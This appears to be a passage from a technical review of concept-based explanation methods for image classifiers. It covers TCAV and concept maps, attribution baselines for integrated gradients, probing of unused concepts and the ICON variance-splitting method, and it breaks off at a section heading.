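The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion about influence. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic dataset of images that each contain several small shapes with different colours and textures. In one network trained on it, "cross" counted towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although a linear classifier could detect shapes in each layer with over 93% accuracy. Such reversals weren't the norm, but for 23% of the concept-class pairs in Elements, and 14% of those in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers with significant scores gave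 the opposite sign to the rest.

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement between layers by merging their CAVs. They compress the CAVs to a common length, train a network to make one concept's vectors similar across layers, and fuse these into a single vector. Decoders then turn the fused vector back into a CAV for each layer. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, the standard deviation of the TCAV scores across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

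The agreement across layers is less impressive than it sounds, because the training directly minimises variation between them. The scores could agree and still be wrong, and if layers do represent different components of a concept, forcing agreement hides a real difference. He and colleagues also show that the fused CAVs give tighter maps. Their map for "striped" stays on the zebra, while the original also marks parts of the sky. This would be a more useful result, but the evidence is only example pictures for three concepts, with no measure of how accurately the maps locate them.

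The fused CAVs resisted tampering better. When He and colleagues altered the "dotted" example pictures to make dots look important for zebras, the ordinary CAV's score in the targeted layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the fused CAV's rose from 0.38 to 0.49. For most purposes, though, Nicolson and colleagues' advice to compare CAVs from several layers seems safer, because it leaves any disagreement between them visible.

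### Concepts that share a direction

A CAV named after one concept may also represent another, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements and compared the "red" and "triangle" CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When colours and shapes were independent, the two CAVs had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the similarity was slightly positive. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, the "red" CAV was almost as similar to "triangle" as to other "red" CAVs.

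In the last case, a map for "red" could highlight a triangle of any colour. Entanglement can also make an unused concept look influential. A different way of computing the CAV is unlikely to fix this if training never required the network to separate the concepts. Test pictures that contain only one of the concepts, such as blue triangles and red squares, at least show which one the map highlights.

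CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" CAV also meant "not blue" and "not green". This can darken a map where it should be bright. Suppose a channel for red has a weight of 1 and a channel for blue has a weight of −1. If one cell of the map covers parts of a red triangle and a blue square, with a red activation of 4 and a blue activation of 3, its value is only 4 − 3 = 1.

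Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the similarities between CAVs make sense. Regular and irregular streaks, for example, should have dissimilar CAVs. A surprising similarity is a reason to look at the example pictures before trusting either concept's map.

A CAV can also encode where a concept is. If it has a separate entry for every position and channel, and all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, its entries on the right will be close to zero. Nicolson and colleagues detect this by plotting the overall size of the entries at each position. They also used location-specific CAVs to test a network that recognised "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random directions.

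De Santis and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the CAV over positions, but their maps therefore can't represent a concept defined by its position. An averaged CAV for "dark corners", for example, would probably mark dark areas anywhere in a skin photo.

### How strong an activation has to be

A map also needs a threshold above which a position counts as showing the concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this threshold in transformers, which cut a picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. A token's concept score is its dot product with the concept's direction.

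One study compared tokens that cover a concept with background tokens, which come from pictures that lack it. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens on the concept scored higher than 98% of background tokens. The other 60% may still score somewhat higher than the background on average, but an analyst couldn't confidently tell any one of them from background. In a photo of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog.

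The highest scores were much more reliable. Most pictures with a concept had at least one token above the 98th percentile, so Goldberg and colleagues detected concepts by checking whether a picture's highest score passed a threshold. They measured success by F1, which is 1 only if a detector finds every picture with the concept and flags no others. These are the results for a Llama model that processes pictures and text:

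| Dataset | Highest token score | Average token score | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of the tokens on the concept passed the threshold. The threshold probably has to be this strict because a picture has many patches. In a picture with 200 patches, about four would pass a threshold at the background's 98th percentile even when the concept is absent.

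Goldberg and colleagues explain the extreme scores by attention, the step in which each token takes in a weighted mix of all the tokens. They consider a part of the network that responds to the concept, where token $i$'s score changes from $s_i$ to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are proportional to $e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$ and add up to 1 for each token, so a token with a high score draws mostly on high-scoring tokens. For example, if one token scores 2, one scores 1 and eighteen score 0, and $\lambda = \gamma = 1$, the scores after one step are about 3.46, 1.62 and 0.15. The gap between the top two scores grows from 1 to 1.84, while the gap between the middle score and the background grows from 1 to only 1.47.

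The highest-scoring tokens also help locate a concept within a picture. For each picture, Goldberg and colleagues averaged these tokens and used the result, instead of the general concept direction, as the target for standard attribution methods. For the Llama model on COCO, this matched or improved the overlap with human-drawn regions for all nine methods tested. However, setting the thresholds requires labelled pictures, and the comparison left out pictures in which no token passed the threshold.

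These results are for transformers and may not carry over to convolutional networks. But De Santis and colleagues' maps for convolutional networks also have a fairly lenient lower bound. They set it at the median of a summary value for pictures without the concept. A map's maximum is never below its summary value, so at least half of those pictures have a cell at or above the bound. On the tagged pictures, the resulting highlighting was almost invisible because the upper bound was much higher. With a vaguer concept, the bounds may be closer together, and a faint patch on the map would mean little.

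### What one cell of the map depends on

A bright spot on a concept map can depend on a much larger area of the image than the pixels beneath it, though users naturally read it as evidence from those pixels. In a convolutional network, this area is the receptive field. After one layer with a 3 × 3 kernel, each activation depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A second such layer expands this to 5 × 5, and pooling makes the area grow faster.

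In a VGG16, the last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid for a 224 × 224 pixel picture. Each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels on the map, but its receptive field is 196 × 196 pixels, or about 77% of the picture for a cell near the centre. A cell over the sky can therefore respond to a nearby zebra. Pixels in the middle of the field usually matter more, though, because more paths lead from them to the cell. With two 3 × 3 layers, for example, the central pixel has nine paths and a corner pixel has one.

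Enlarging the map hides how coarse it is. On a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a surgical marker 10 pixels wide shows up as a blob at least three times as wide. Interpolation smooths the edges between cells, so the enlarged map can look like a precise outline even though the network produced only 49 numbers.

In a vision transformer, attention can move information between any two patches in a single layer, so information about a concept can reach even distant patches. In the 20-token calculation, the eighteen background tokens rose from 0 to 0.15 purely by taking in the other two tokens' scores. Goldberg and colleagues took their background tokens only from pictures without the concept, to avoid this leakage. Their 40% figure therefore doesn't cover the comparison between a concept and its surroundings in the same picture, which matters most for location and is probably harder.

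An analyst can test whether the concept score over the sky depends on the zebra by covering the zebra and running the picture through the classifier again. If the score falls, at least some of it came from the zebra.

### Tests on birds

The most direct tests use CUB, about 11,800 photos of 200 bird species labelled for 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Saralajew (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined concept bottleneck models, which here compute the species from predicted concepts. He located the evidence for each concept and covered parts of the birds. The models' local scores for body, wing and tail concepts relied on the head. In a variant called the concept embedding model, covering the part that a concept describes hardly changed the concept's score.

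This is partly because models trained on CUB usually get the same concept labels for every bird of a species. A network that recognises the species from its head can therefore predict the tail colour without using the tail. The prediction is often right, but a map for "tail colour" would mark the head. These networks were trained to predict concepts, so the result isn't direct evidence about CAVs in an ordinary classifier. But a CAV could pick up the same shortcut if its example pictures come from only a few species.

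*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that learn concepts without human labels. In its examples, most heat maps for individual concepts fell on irrelevant regions or on several parts at once. The paper's model, designed to tie concepts to the right regions, placed them more accurately but still made some errors.

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tested maps made from CAVs. The paper used a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which takes an ordinary trained network, scores each concept with a CAV, and trains a linear layer to predict the class from those scores. Its maps are the same weighted sums of feature maps that De Santis and colleagues use, without the ReLU or the rescaling. For 89 concepts tied to a body part, it checked whether the brightest region contained the part's centre. The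 table gives the results for the concept that contributed most to each prediction, next to the rate for a randomly placed region of the same size.

| Share of the picture marked | Contains the right part | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps did only slightly better than chance, and part of that advantage may come from highlighting the bird in general rather than the named part. One map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and another for "blue crown" marked the area around the leg.

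In this model, a concept's score is proportional to the average of its map, so the map correctly shows which cells the score comes from, and these failures aren't caused by how the map is drawn. The CAVs must be responding either to something other than the named part or to the named part through cells some distance from it. Covering the part would distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether the concept is in the picture at all

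Aysel and colleagues also checked whether the concepts ranked as most important to the model were in the picture. The result depends heavily on the ranking method.

| Ranking | Top concept is present, all test pictures | Correctly classified pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for the class | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| Concept score × weight | 49.3% | 55.4% |
| Concept score | 84.3% | 85.4% |

The 39% figure comes from ranking concepts by class weight alone, which gives the same top concept for every picture the model assigns to a species, whether or not the concept is visible. Aysel and colleagues base their argument on each concept's score multiplied by its weight, because that product is the concept's contribution to the logit. By that measure, the top concept was present about half the time. For an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

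This may be a failure of detection, or the model may be correctly using the concept's absence as evidence. For example, if "white throat" has a score of −2 and a weight of −1.5, its contribution is +3. An explanation that lists only "white throat" would still mislead a reader, and showing the sign of the score would help. The test can't distinguish such cases from those in which the model wrongly detected a white throat.

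The 84% figure is the better measure of concept presence because it comes from the CAV scores alone. However, it covers only the highest-scoring concept in each picture, which should be the easiest to detect, and the figure falls to 77% for the top five. Some of the errors may also be in the labels. Saralajew found that CUB's species-level concept labels match the labels for individual photos only about 82% of the time.

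## What counts as the absence of a concept

A contribution score depends on the baseline, the input the analyst compares the picture with, even when the concept activation vector (CAV) is good and the concept is plainly in the picture. In the meadow photo, stripes contributed 3 points to the toy zebra classifier's logit, $6\cdot\min(s,0.5) + h + 0\cdot g$, relative to a baseline with no stripes, hooves or grass. Integrated gradients (IG) assigns different contributions when other baselines are used.

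| Baseline | Baseline's logit | Stripes | Hooves | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ($s=0$, $h=0$, $g=0$) | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Average photo ($s=0.2$, $h=0.2$, $g=1$) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Half-striped ($s=0.5$, $h=0$, $g=0$) | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, $s$ rises from 0.2 to 1. The gradient is 6 until $s$ reaches 0.5, three-eighths of the way along, and 0 after that, so it averages 2.25. Multiplying this average by the change in $s$, 0.8, gives 1.8.

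Each row is calculated correctly, and its credits add up to the photo's logit minus the baseline's. Stripes add 3 points compared with no stripes, 1.8 compared with a typical photo, and nothing compared with an animal that already has enough stripes to reach the cap.

### Dark pixels and silent channels

IG multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. A pixel that equals the baseline therefore gets no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. With the most common baseline, a black picture, black pixels get no credit.

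Suppose a skin-cancer classifier's logit falls by 4 points as any one pixel goes from black (0) to white (1), because moles are dark. The table shows the credit assigned to a black pixel inside a mole and to a pixel of the surrounding skin with a brightness of 0.7.

| Baseline | Mole pixel | Skin pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −2.8 |
| Skin tone (0.7) | 2.8 | 0 |
| White (1) | 4 | 1.2 |

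With the black baseline, the map leaves the mole blank and shows the healthy skin as evidence against cancer. A white baseline fixes this but would hide white pixels instead.

Activations have the same problem. With a baseline of zeros, an inactive channel gets no credit, although its inactivity may matter. One of the networks trained on tagged pictures labelled any picture without a C or T tag a zebra. If a channel for the C tag lowers the zebra logit by 4 points per unit, it gets 0 credit in an untagged picture with the zero baseline. With an average baseline, which might be 0.3 for that channel, it gets $(0 - 0.3)\times(-4) = 1.2$. An average baseline can therefore give credit for a concept's absence. The concept attribution of De Santis and colleagues would still omit that credit, because the concept map is blank where there is no tag.

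The common baselines each have a version in pixels and one in activations.

| Baseline | In pixels | In activations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A black picture | Every channel silent | No credit for dark pixels or silent channels |
| Mean | The average of many pictures | Their average feature maps | Common concepts are already partly present |
| Blurred | The same picture out of focus | Smoothed feature maps | Large, even areas survive the blur |
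| Noise | Random pixels | Random activations | Unlike any real picture |
| Averaged | IG from many real pictures, then the average credit | The same, from their activations | The paths blend unrelated pictures |
| Counterfactual | The same picture without the concept | The same activations without the concept | Only as good as the edit |

### States the network never meets

The baseline for absence sets every channel to zero at every position. A ReLU channel does output zero when it doesn't detect its pattern, but there may be no picture that makes every channel zero everywhere. Even a black picture usually produces some activation, because most layers add a learned constant to each channel. Zero can also mean that a concept is present. Some channels in *What is Missing?* encode a concept's absence, so setting one of them to zero amounts to adding the concept.

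Training corrects a network only on activations that its training pictures produce. Suppose the toy classifier also adds 5 points to the zebra logit when all activations are below 0.1. No real photo triggers this, so the flaw never affects accuracy. But the all-zero baseline now has a logit of 5, and the credits for the meadow photo must add up to 3.5 − 5 = −1.5, as if the photo contained evidence against a zebra. De Santis and colleagues' formula would give every concept a score of 0, because it gives no credit when the class's logit doesn't rise.

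A realistic baseline doesn't remove the problem entirely, because IG also uses the gradients at every point on the path between the baseline and the picture. The midpoint between a photo of a church and a photo of a zebra, for example, looks like a double exposure. An analyst can at least run the network on the baseline and a few points along the path and look for implausible class scores.

### A healthy version of the same scan

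Disease can appear in a medical image as missing signal, so using dark pixels to represent absence is a serious problem there. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) compared baselines on three kinds of image in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. Oesophageal manometry records pressure in the gullet during a swallow, and several disorders appear as low or absent pressure. On a chest X-ray, air around a collapsed lung can appear as a dark region. In the brain MRI scans, by contrast, the tumours are mostly bright.

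They argue that a baseline should have a neutral score for the disease, be a plausible scan, and be close to the scan under examination. A healthy version of the same scan, called a counterfactual, would meet all three conditions.

Two methods generated the counterfactuals. The first uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress the scan into a short code, then adjusts the code to try to get a decoded scan that the classifier labels healthy with 99% confidence. The second uses a diffusion model to add noise to the scan and then remove it while steering towards a healthy result, without using the classifier.

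Each test scan had a mask marking the diseased region. The table gives the share of IG's credit that fell outside the mask, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Averaged over 50 training scans | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
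| Counterfactual (VAE) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

A counterfactual baseline did best on all three, but most of the credit still fell outside the mask. On chest X-rays, the blurred baseline did nearly as well. The chest counterfactuals were also the least convincing. Measured by distance in the classifier's activations, diseased chest X-rays were 414 from real healthy ones, and the VAE's counterfactuals were still 388 away. For brain scans, the VAE cut the distance from 1,240 to 291.

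Black was the best of the standard single baselines for brain scans, as expected, since the tumours are bright. But black also beat white on manometry, where disease often shows up as low pressure, so brightness alone doesn't explain the results.

Using someone else's healthy scan is simpler but worked less well. On brain MRI, 75% of the credit fell outside the mask with a random healthy scan and 83% with the average of all healthy scans. Subtracting the counterfactual from the scan and using the difference as the explanation put about 90% outside the mask, because the difference includes changes that the classifier ignores.

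The masks show where the disease is, but the classifier may not be using that region. IG gives no attribution to pixels that the counterfactual leaves unchanged. Suppose a classifier relies partly on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. If the counterfactual removes the tumour but keeps the label, the IG map will highlight only the tumour and miss the classifier's use of the label. A counterfactual guided by the classifier is less likely to miss it, since it may have to change the label to get a healthy prediction. With either kind of counterfactual, an auditor should check its disease score. If the score stays high, something other than the removed region is keeping it high.

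Geiger and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the true counterfactual. They implanted tumour-shaped objects in half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. Each altered scan therefore had an exact healthy counterpart, the original scan. As they moved the baseline from the original scan towards black, the maps gradually got worse at picking out the implant. This is stronger evidence for counterfactual baselines, because the implant was the only systematic difference the classifier could learn.

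They prove a related result. For a smooth enough classifier, the error in the credits is at most a constant times the distance between the baseline $b$ and the true counterfactual $b^*$:

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b) - \mathrm{IG}(x;b^*)\rVert \le C\,\lVert b - b^*\rVert$$

This only limits the worst case, so a closer baseline can still give a worse map.

### Removal needs a replacement value

An analyst who removes a concept has to put something in its place. Changing the stripes in the toy photo to 0, 0.2 or 0.5 lowers the logit by 3, 1.8 or 0 respectively, the same values IG gives from the three baselines. Covering part of a picture with grey or setting a channel to zero also involves choosing a replacement.

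De Santis and colleagues' deletion test removes only the part of a concept's activation that exceeds $\beta$, the average for random pictures. In the earlier two-channel example, $\beta = 0.2$ took the zebra's flank from $(4, 0)$ to $(1.2, 1.4)$, which counts as no more striped than a random picture. With $\beta = 0$, it would have ended at $(0.8, 1.6)$, which has no activation along the CAV.

Geiger and colleagues ran deletion tests on medical scans, using three replacements for the deleted pixels: the scan's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average value at that position in healthy scans. The results changed with the replacement, and they found no clear criterion for choosing one.

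Geiger and colleagues also made a reference map by taking the black-baseline map and deleting all credit outside the disease mask. This map didn't consistently do well in the removal tests. The classifier may have been using information outside the mask, or the replaced pixels may have disrupted it by looking unnatural. They couldn't tell these explanations apart and decided not to use removal tests to judge medical relevance. The first explanation would be an important finding for an auditor, so it is worth repeating a removal with several replacements to see which conclusions hold.

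### How much the baseline changes Visual-TCAV

The choice of baseline would matter less if reasonable choices gave similar scores. De Santis and colleagues tested whether they do for Visual-TCAV by replacing its all-zero feature maps with either the mean feature map of a pool of random pictures or random noise centred on that mean, with a spread matched to the layer's activations. They tested seven layers in each of three networks, using 200 pictures for each of five concept-class pairs.

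Replacing the zero baseline with the mean or noise baseline hardly changed the ranking of pictures by concept attribution. The rank correlations with the zero baseline, averaged by network or by layer, were all about 0.96 or higher. The scores changed more in deeper layers. The average absolute difference from the zero baseline grew from 0.005 in the earliest layer to 0.027 in the last for the mean baseline, and from 0.008 to 0.047 for noise. Attributions are also larger in deeper layers, which probably explains much of this growth.

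This is a fair reply to the worry that Visual-TCAV's scores are arbitrary, but it covers a narrow range of concepts. The pairs were striped zebras, honeycombed honeycombs, chequered crossword puzzles, waffled waffle irons and brass French horns. Each concept is typical of its class and probably rare in random pictures, so the mean baseline should contain little of it and resemble the zero baseline in the relevant channels. A common concept such as sky could be a harder test.

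The correlations also compare the order of pictures for one concept, while a user often wants the order of concepts in one picture. Suppose "striped" scores 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38 in three photos with one baseline, and 0.37, 0.35 and 0.33 with another. The rank correlation is 1, but a second concept that scores 0.375 in every photo with both baselines would rank below "striped" with the first baseline and above it with the second. The average differences in the test were under 0.05, so swaps like this seem likely only between concepts with similar scores, at least for concepts like these five.

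Visual-TCAV's scaling can also hide the effect of changing the baseline, because the class with the largest rise always gets a total of 1. In the toy photo, the scaled credit for stripes is $3/3.5 = 0.86$ with the zero baseline and $1.8/2.1 = 0.86$ with the average photo as the baseline, even though their contribution in logit points is 40% smaller with the average photo.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

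Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, review earlier comparisons and find no agreement on which baseline is best. Pascal Sturmfels and others found that none of the zero, noise, blurred and maximally distant baselines was best for their task, while Leila Arras and others got better results from average images and channel means than from zeros. Morasso and colleagues also warn that when a baseline is far from the data, the distance can dominate the attributions and make them look similar for members of different classes.

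One proposal is to place the baseline on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the competing classes equally. An algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks one for each input. This gives "neutral" a precise meaning, and the medical results give some support to tailoring the baseline to the input. However, the algorithm was tested only on synthetic data.

Requiring a neutral baseline doesn't determine which baseline to use. If the toy zebra classifier also has a horse logit of $3h$, the all-zero baseline is on the decision boundary because both logits are 0. An animal with $s = 1/6$, $h = 0.5$ and $g = 1$ is also on the boundary, because both logits are 1.5. For the zebra photo, the zebra logit exceeds the horse logit by 2. Relative to the all-zero baseline, stripes contribute 3 to this difference and hooves −1. Relative to the other baseline, stripes contribute 2 and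 hooves 0. The contributions therefore depend on the rule for picking a point on the boundary as well as on the boundary itself.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) put more emphasis on reporting. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they treat the baseline as the answer to the question "Compared to what?" and argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions with the results. For a concept score, a reader would need at least the baseline, the layer where the analyst applied it, and the baseline's class scores.

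They also distinguish two ways of treating a feature as absent. An analyst can replace it with a reference value, or treat it as unknown and average over the data that match the remaining features. The two methods agree in general only when the features are independent. In an equal mix of the savanna and zoo photos from the earlier example, grass always comes with visible hooves. Averaging credits grass with 0.5, because the logit is 4 in photos with grass and 3.5 overall, while replacing the grass credits it with 0.

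### What a contribution can't predict

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a contribution may not predict what happens if the concept changes slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

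These three one-feature models give the idea. The picture has $t = 1$ and the baseline has $t = 0$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Contribution | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(2t,\,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| $\min(3t,\,2-t)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Any complete method gives all three a contribution of 1, so the contribution does not indicate which way the output will move. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the picture can get different contributions if they differ at the baseline.

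The theorem covers any rule that uses only the contributions to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the picture, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

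The proof requires the baseline to include values outside the small range that the question is about, as a black picture usually does. It also requires the possible models to be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

The theorem is about the worst case, so IG may still beat chance on some trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks, changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. On tabular data, IG and SHAP were close to guessing, though simpler methods such as gradients could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, which is a poor stand-in for a concept.

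Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. IG's credits still add up correctly and still describe the change from the baseline along IG's path. The theorem shows that they aren't a reliable guide to a different question, about small changes near the picture. It also doesn't apply directly to De Santis and colleagues' concept attributions, which aren't complete, though it does apply to the kind of credits those attributions are built from.

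Several methods answer the local question. A gradient is reliable for a small enough change. Contributions are reliable when the model is linear, as it is from the last feature maps to the logit in networks such as ResNet50V2. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. In the toy photo, lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.9 leaves the logit at 3.5, and lowering it to 0.4 gives 2.9. These two runs are enough to reveal the plateau, which can't be seen from the contribution of 3 points.

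## Concepts that are detectable but unused

Grass got no credit in the toy zebra classifier with any of the three baselines, but a linear probe trained on the classifier's activations would detect it almost perfectly. An auditor who took the probe's accuracy as a sign of influence would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on grass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, classifies probe results as correlational, which makes them weaker evidence than causal tests of the network's computation.

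### Why unused information stays in a network

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors, and information that later layers don't use causes no errors. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained AlexNet networks to recognise one feature of a picture while other features varied independently of the label. A decoder could read the irrelevant features from the trained networks at better than chance, though less accurately than from an untrained network. So even random kernels preserve much of the information in a picture, and training removes only part of what the task doesn't need.

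Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed the same thing in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, almost the same as for networks trained on an equal number of ordinary examples.

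Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. In networks trained on the full dataset, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 75–84% to 60–63%. Image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet probably inherit unused concepts in a similar way.

In medicine, auditors want to know whether a classifier uses a patient's age, sex or race. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) measures how much a disease classifier encodes age by freezing the classifier and training a linear predictor of age on its second-to-last layer. A separate network trained directly on age gives a practical limit for comparison. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) finds significant information about age, race and sex in the second-to-last layer across several types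 of medical image, but notes that a model may not use it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) summarises earlier shortcut tests as showing that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this doesn't always lead to unfair predictions.

It is safer to infer that an undetectable concept has no influence than that a detectable one has some. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, copy the part of the network between a layer and the output and retrain the copy to detect a concept. If the copy can't learn to detect it, they conclude that the concept can't have influenced the class from that layer. A linear probe's failure would be weaker evidence, because the later layers are nonlinear and may extract a concept that the probe can't. But the copy could fail because it had too few training examples, so its failure isn't conclusive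 either.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property that a probe can detect from a network's activations, then measures the effect on the main task to test whether the network uses that property. According to Rane and colleagues, the predictions often stay the same, though that can also happen when another concept is enough on its own.

### How a correlated concept borrows a score

A probe can also detect a concept that the layer doesn't encode at all. Suppose a layer has one channel, which is 1 for striped animals and 0 for others. The auditor has 100 photos:

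| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 40 | 10 |
| No stripes | 10 | 40 |

A grass probe that predicts "grass" whenever the channel is on will be right in 80 photos. It relies on a correlation of 0.6 between stripes and grass that exists only in the auditor's photos. In photos where stripes and grass were unrelated, the probe would do no better than guessing.

This problem is worse for concept activation vectors (CAVs). The difference of means is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for grass and 1 for stripes. Scaling both to length 1 makes them identical, so TCAV gives grass the same score as stripes. The same would happen if the correlation were only 0.1. With more channels, the two directions would differ, but the grass CAV would still contain some of the stripe direction.

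Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurately a probe can detect an object from correlated features alone. For each of 148 objects, they trained an ordinary probe on a ResNet50 with 50 pictures of the object and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples 50 pictures that lacked the object but that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing it. The second probe detected the real object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing.

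The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity arises because the second probe learned from pictures that the first had scored highly. Some of those pictures may also have contained the object but lacked a label for it. Even so, the 74% is a strong reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as proof that it detects the intended concept.

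### Splitting a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues argue that these errors come from scoring each concept separately. Their method, ICON, scores all the concepts together and measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each one explains. The auditor needs pictures labelled for every concept and with the correct answer to the classifier's task.

ICON standardises the activations $H$ and the labels $C$, then uses partial least squares to find a weighted mix of each that vary together as much as possible:

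$$\max_{u,\,v}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\, Cv), \qquad \lVert u\rVert = \lVert v\rVert = 1$$

It subtracts this pair of mixes from the data and looks for another, stopping when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

Within each pair, ICON ranks the labels by their squared weights in $v$. The top label gets credit for all the variance it can explain in the mix of activations, the next gets credit for whatever it adds, and so on. Adding up the credit over all the pairs gives each concept $k$ an importance $I_k$ and the outcome an importance $I_y$. The remainder $U$ is the variance that none of the labels explains:

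$$\sum_k I_k + I_y + U = 1$$

In the 100 photos, stripes explain all of the channel's variance, and grass alone would explain 36% of it, the square of its correlation with the channel. Statisticians have several ways of dividing the overlap between the two concepts.

| Rule | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Score each concept alone (marginal $R^2$) | 1 | 0.36 |
| Count only what is lost without the concept (partial $R^2$) | 0.64 | 0 |
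| Average over both orders (Shapley $R^2$) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 1 | 0 |

ICON's answer is the right one here, since the channel responds only to stripes.

### The simulation

To test ICON against known concept importances, Rane and colleagues generated small pictures of coloured shapes and trained 90 networks on them. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the pictures and 85 didn't, though many of the 85 correlated with one of the 15. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that resulted from changing the concept in the program that generated the pictures.

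The true values show how much unused information a layer can hold. Thirteen of the concepts affected the picture but were unrelated to the outcome. Two layers before the logit, they accounted for 72–84% of the variance that the concepts and the true signal produced, but at the logit they accounted for only 1–2%.

As the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a concept in the picture rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's score for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, and marginal $R^2$ grew by a factor of 8 to 16. ICON's score grew by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.2. Partial $R^2$ didn't grow, but irrelevant concepts already scored higher on it than on ICON when the correlation was 0.

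The overall error runs from 0 for a perfect match with the true values to 1 for complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal $R^2$) |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial $R^2$) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial $R^2$) |

The comparison is fairest to the statistical methods, because they also divide variance. Probe and CAV scores measure something else, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of the error in these scores reflects the difference in scales. Importance comes closest to influence on the output at the logit, where ICON has no advantage.

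A bigger limitation is that the simulation doesn't show what happens when a network uses two correlated concepts. The 15 concepts that affected the pictures were independent of one another, and each correlated concept had no effect of its own but was correlated with one that did. Giving shared variance to the strongest concept is a very good rule under those conditions.

### The microscope artifact

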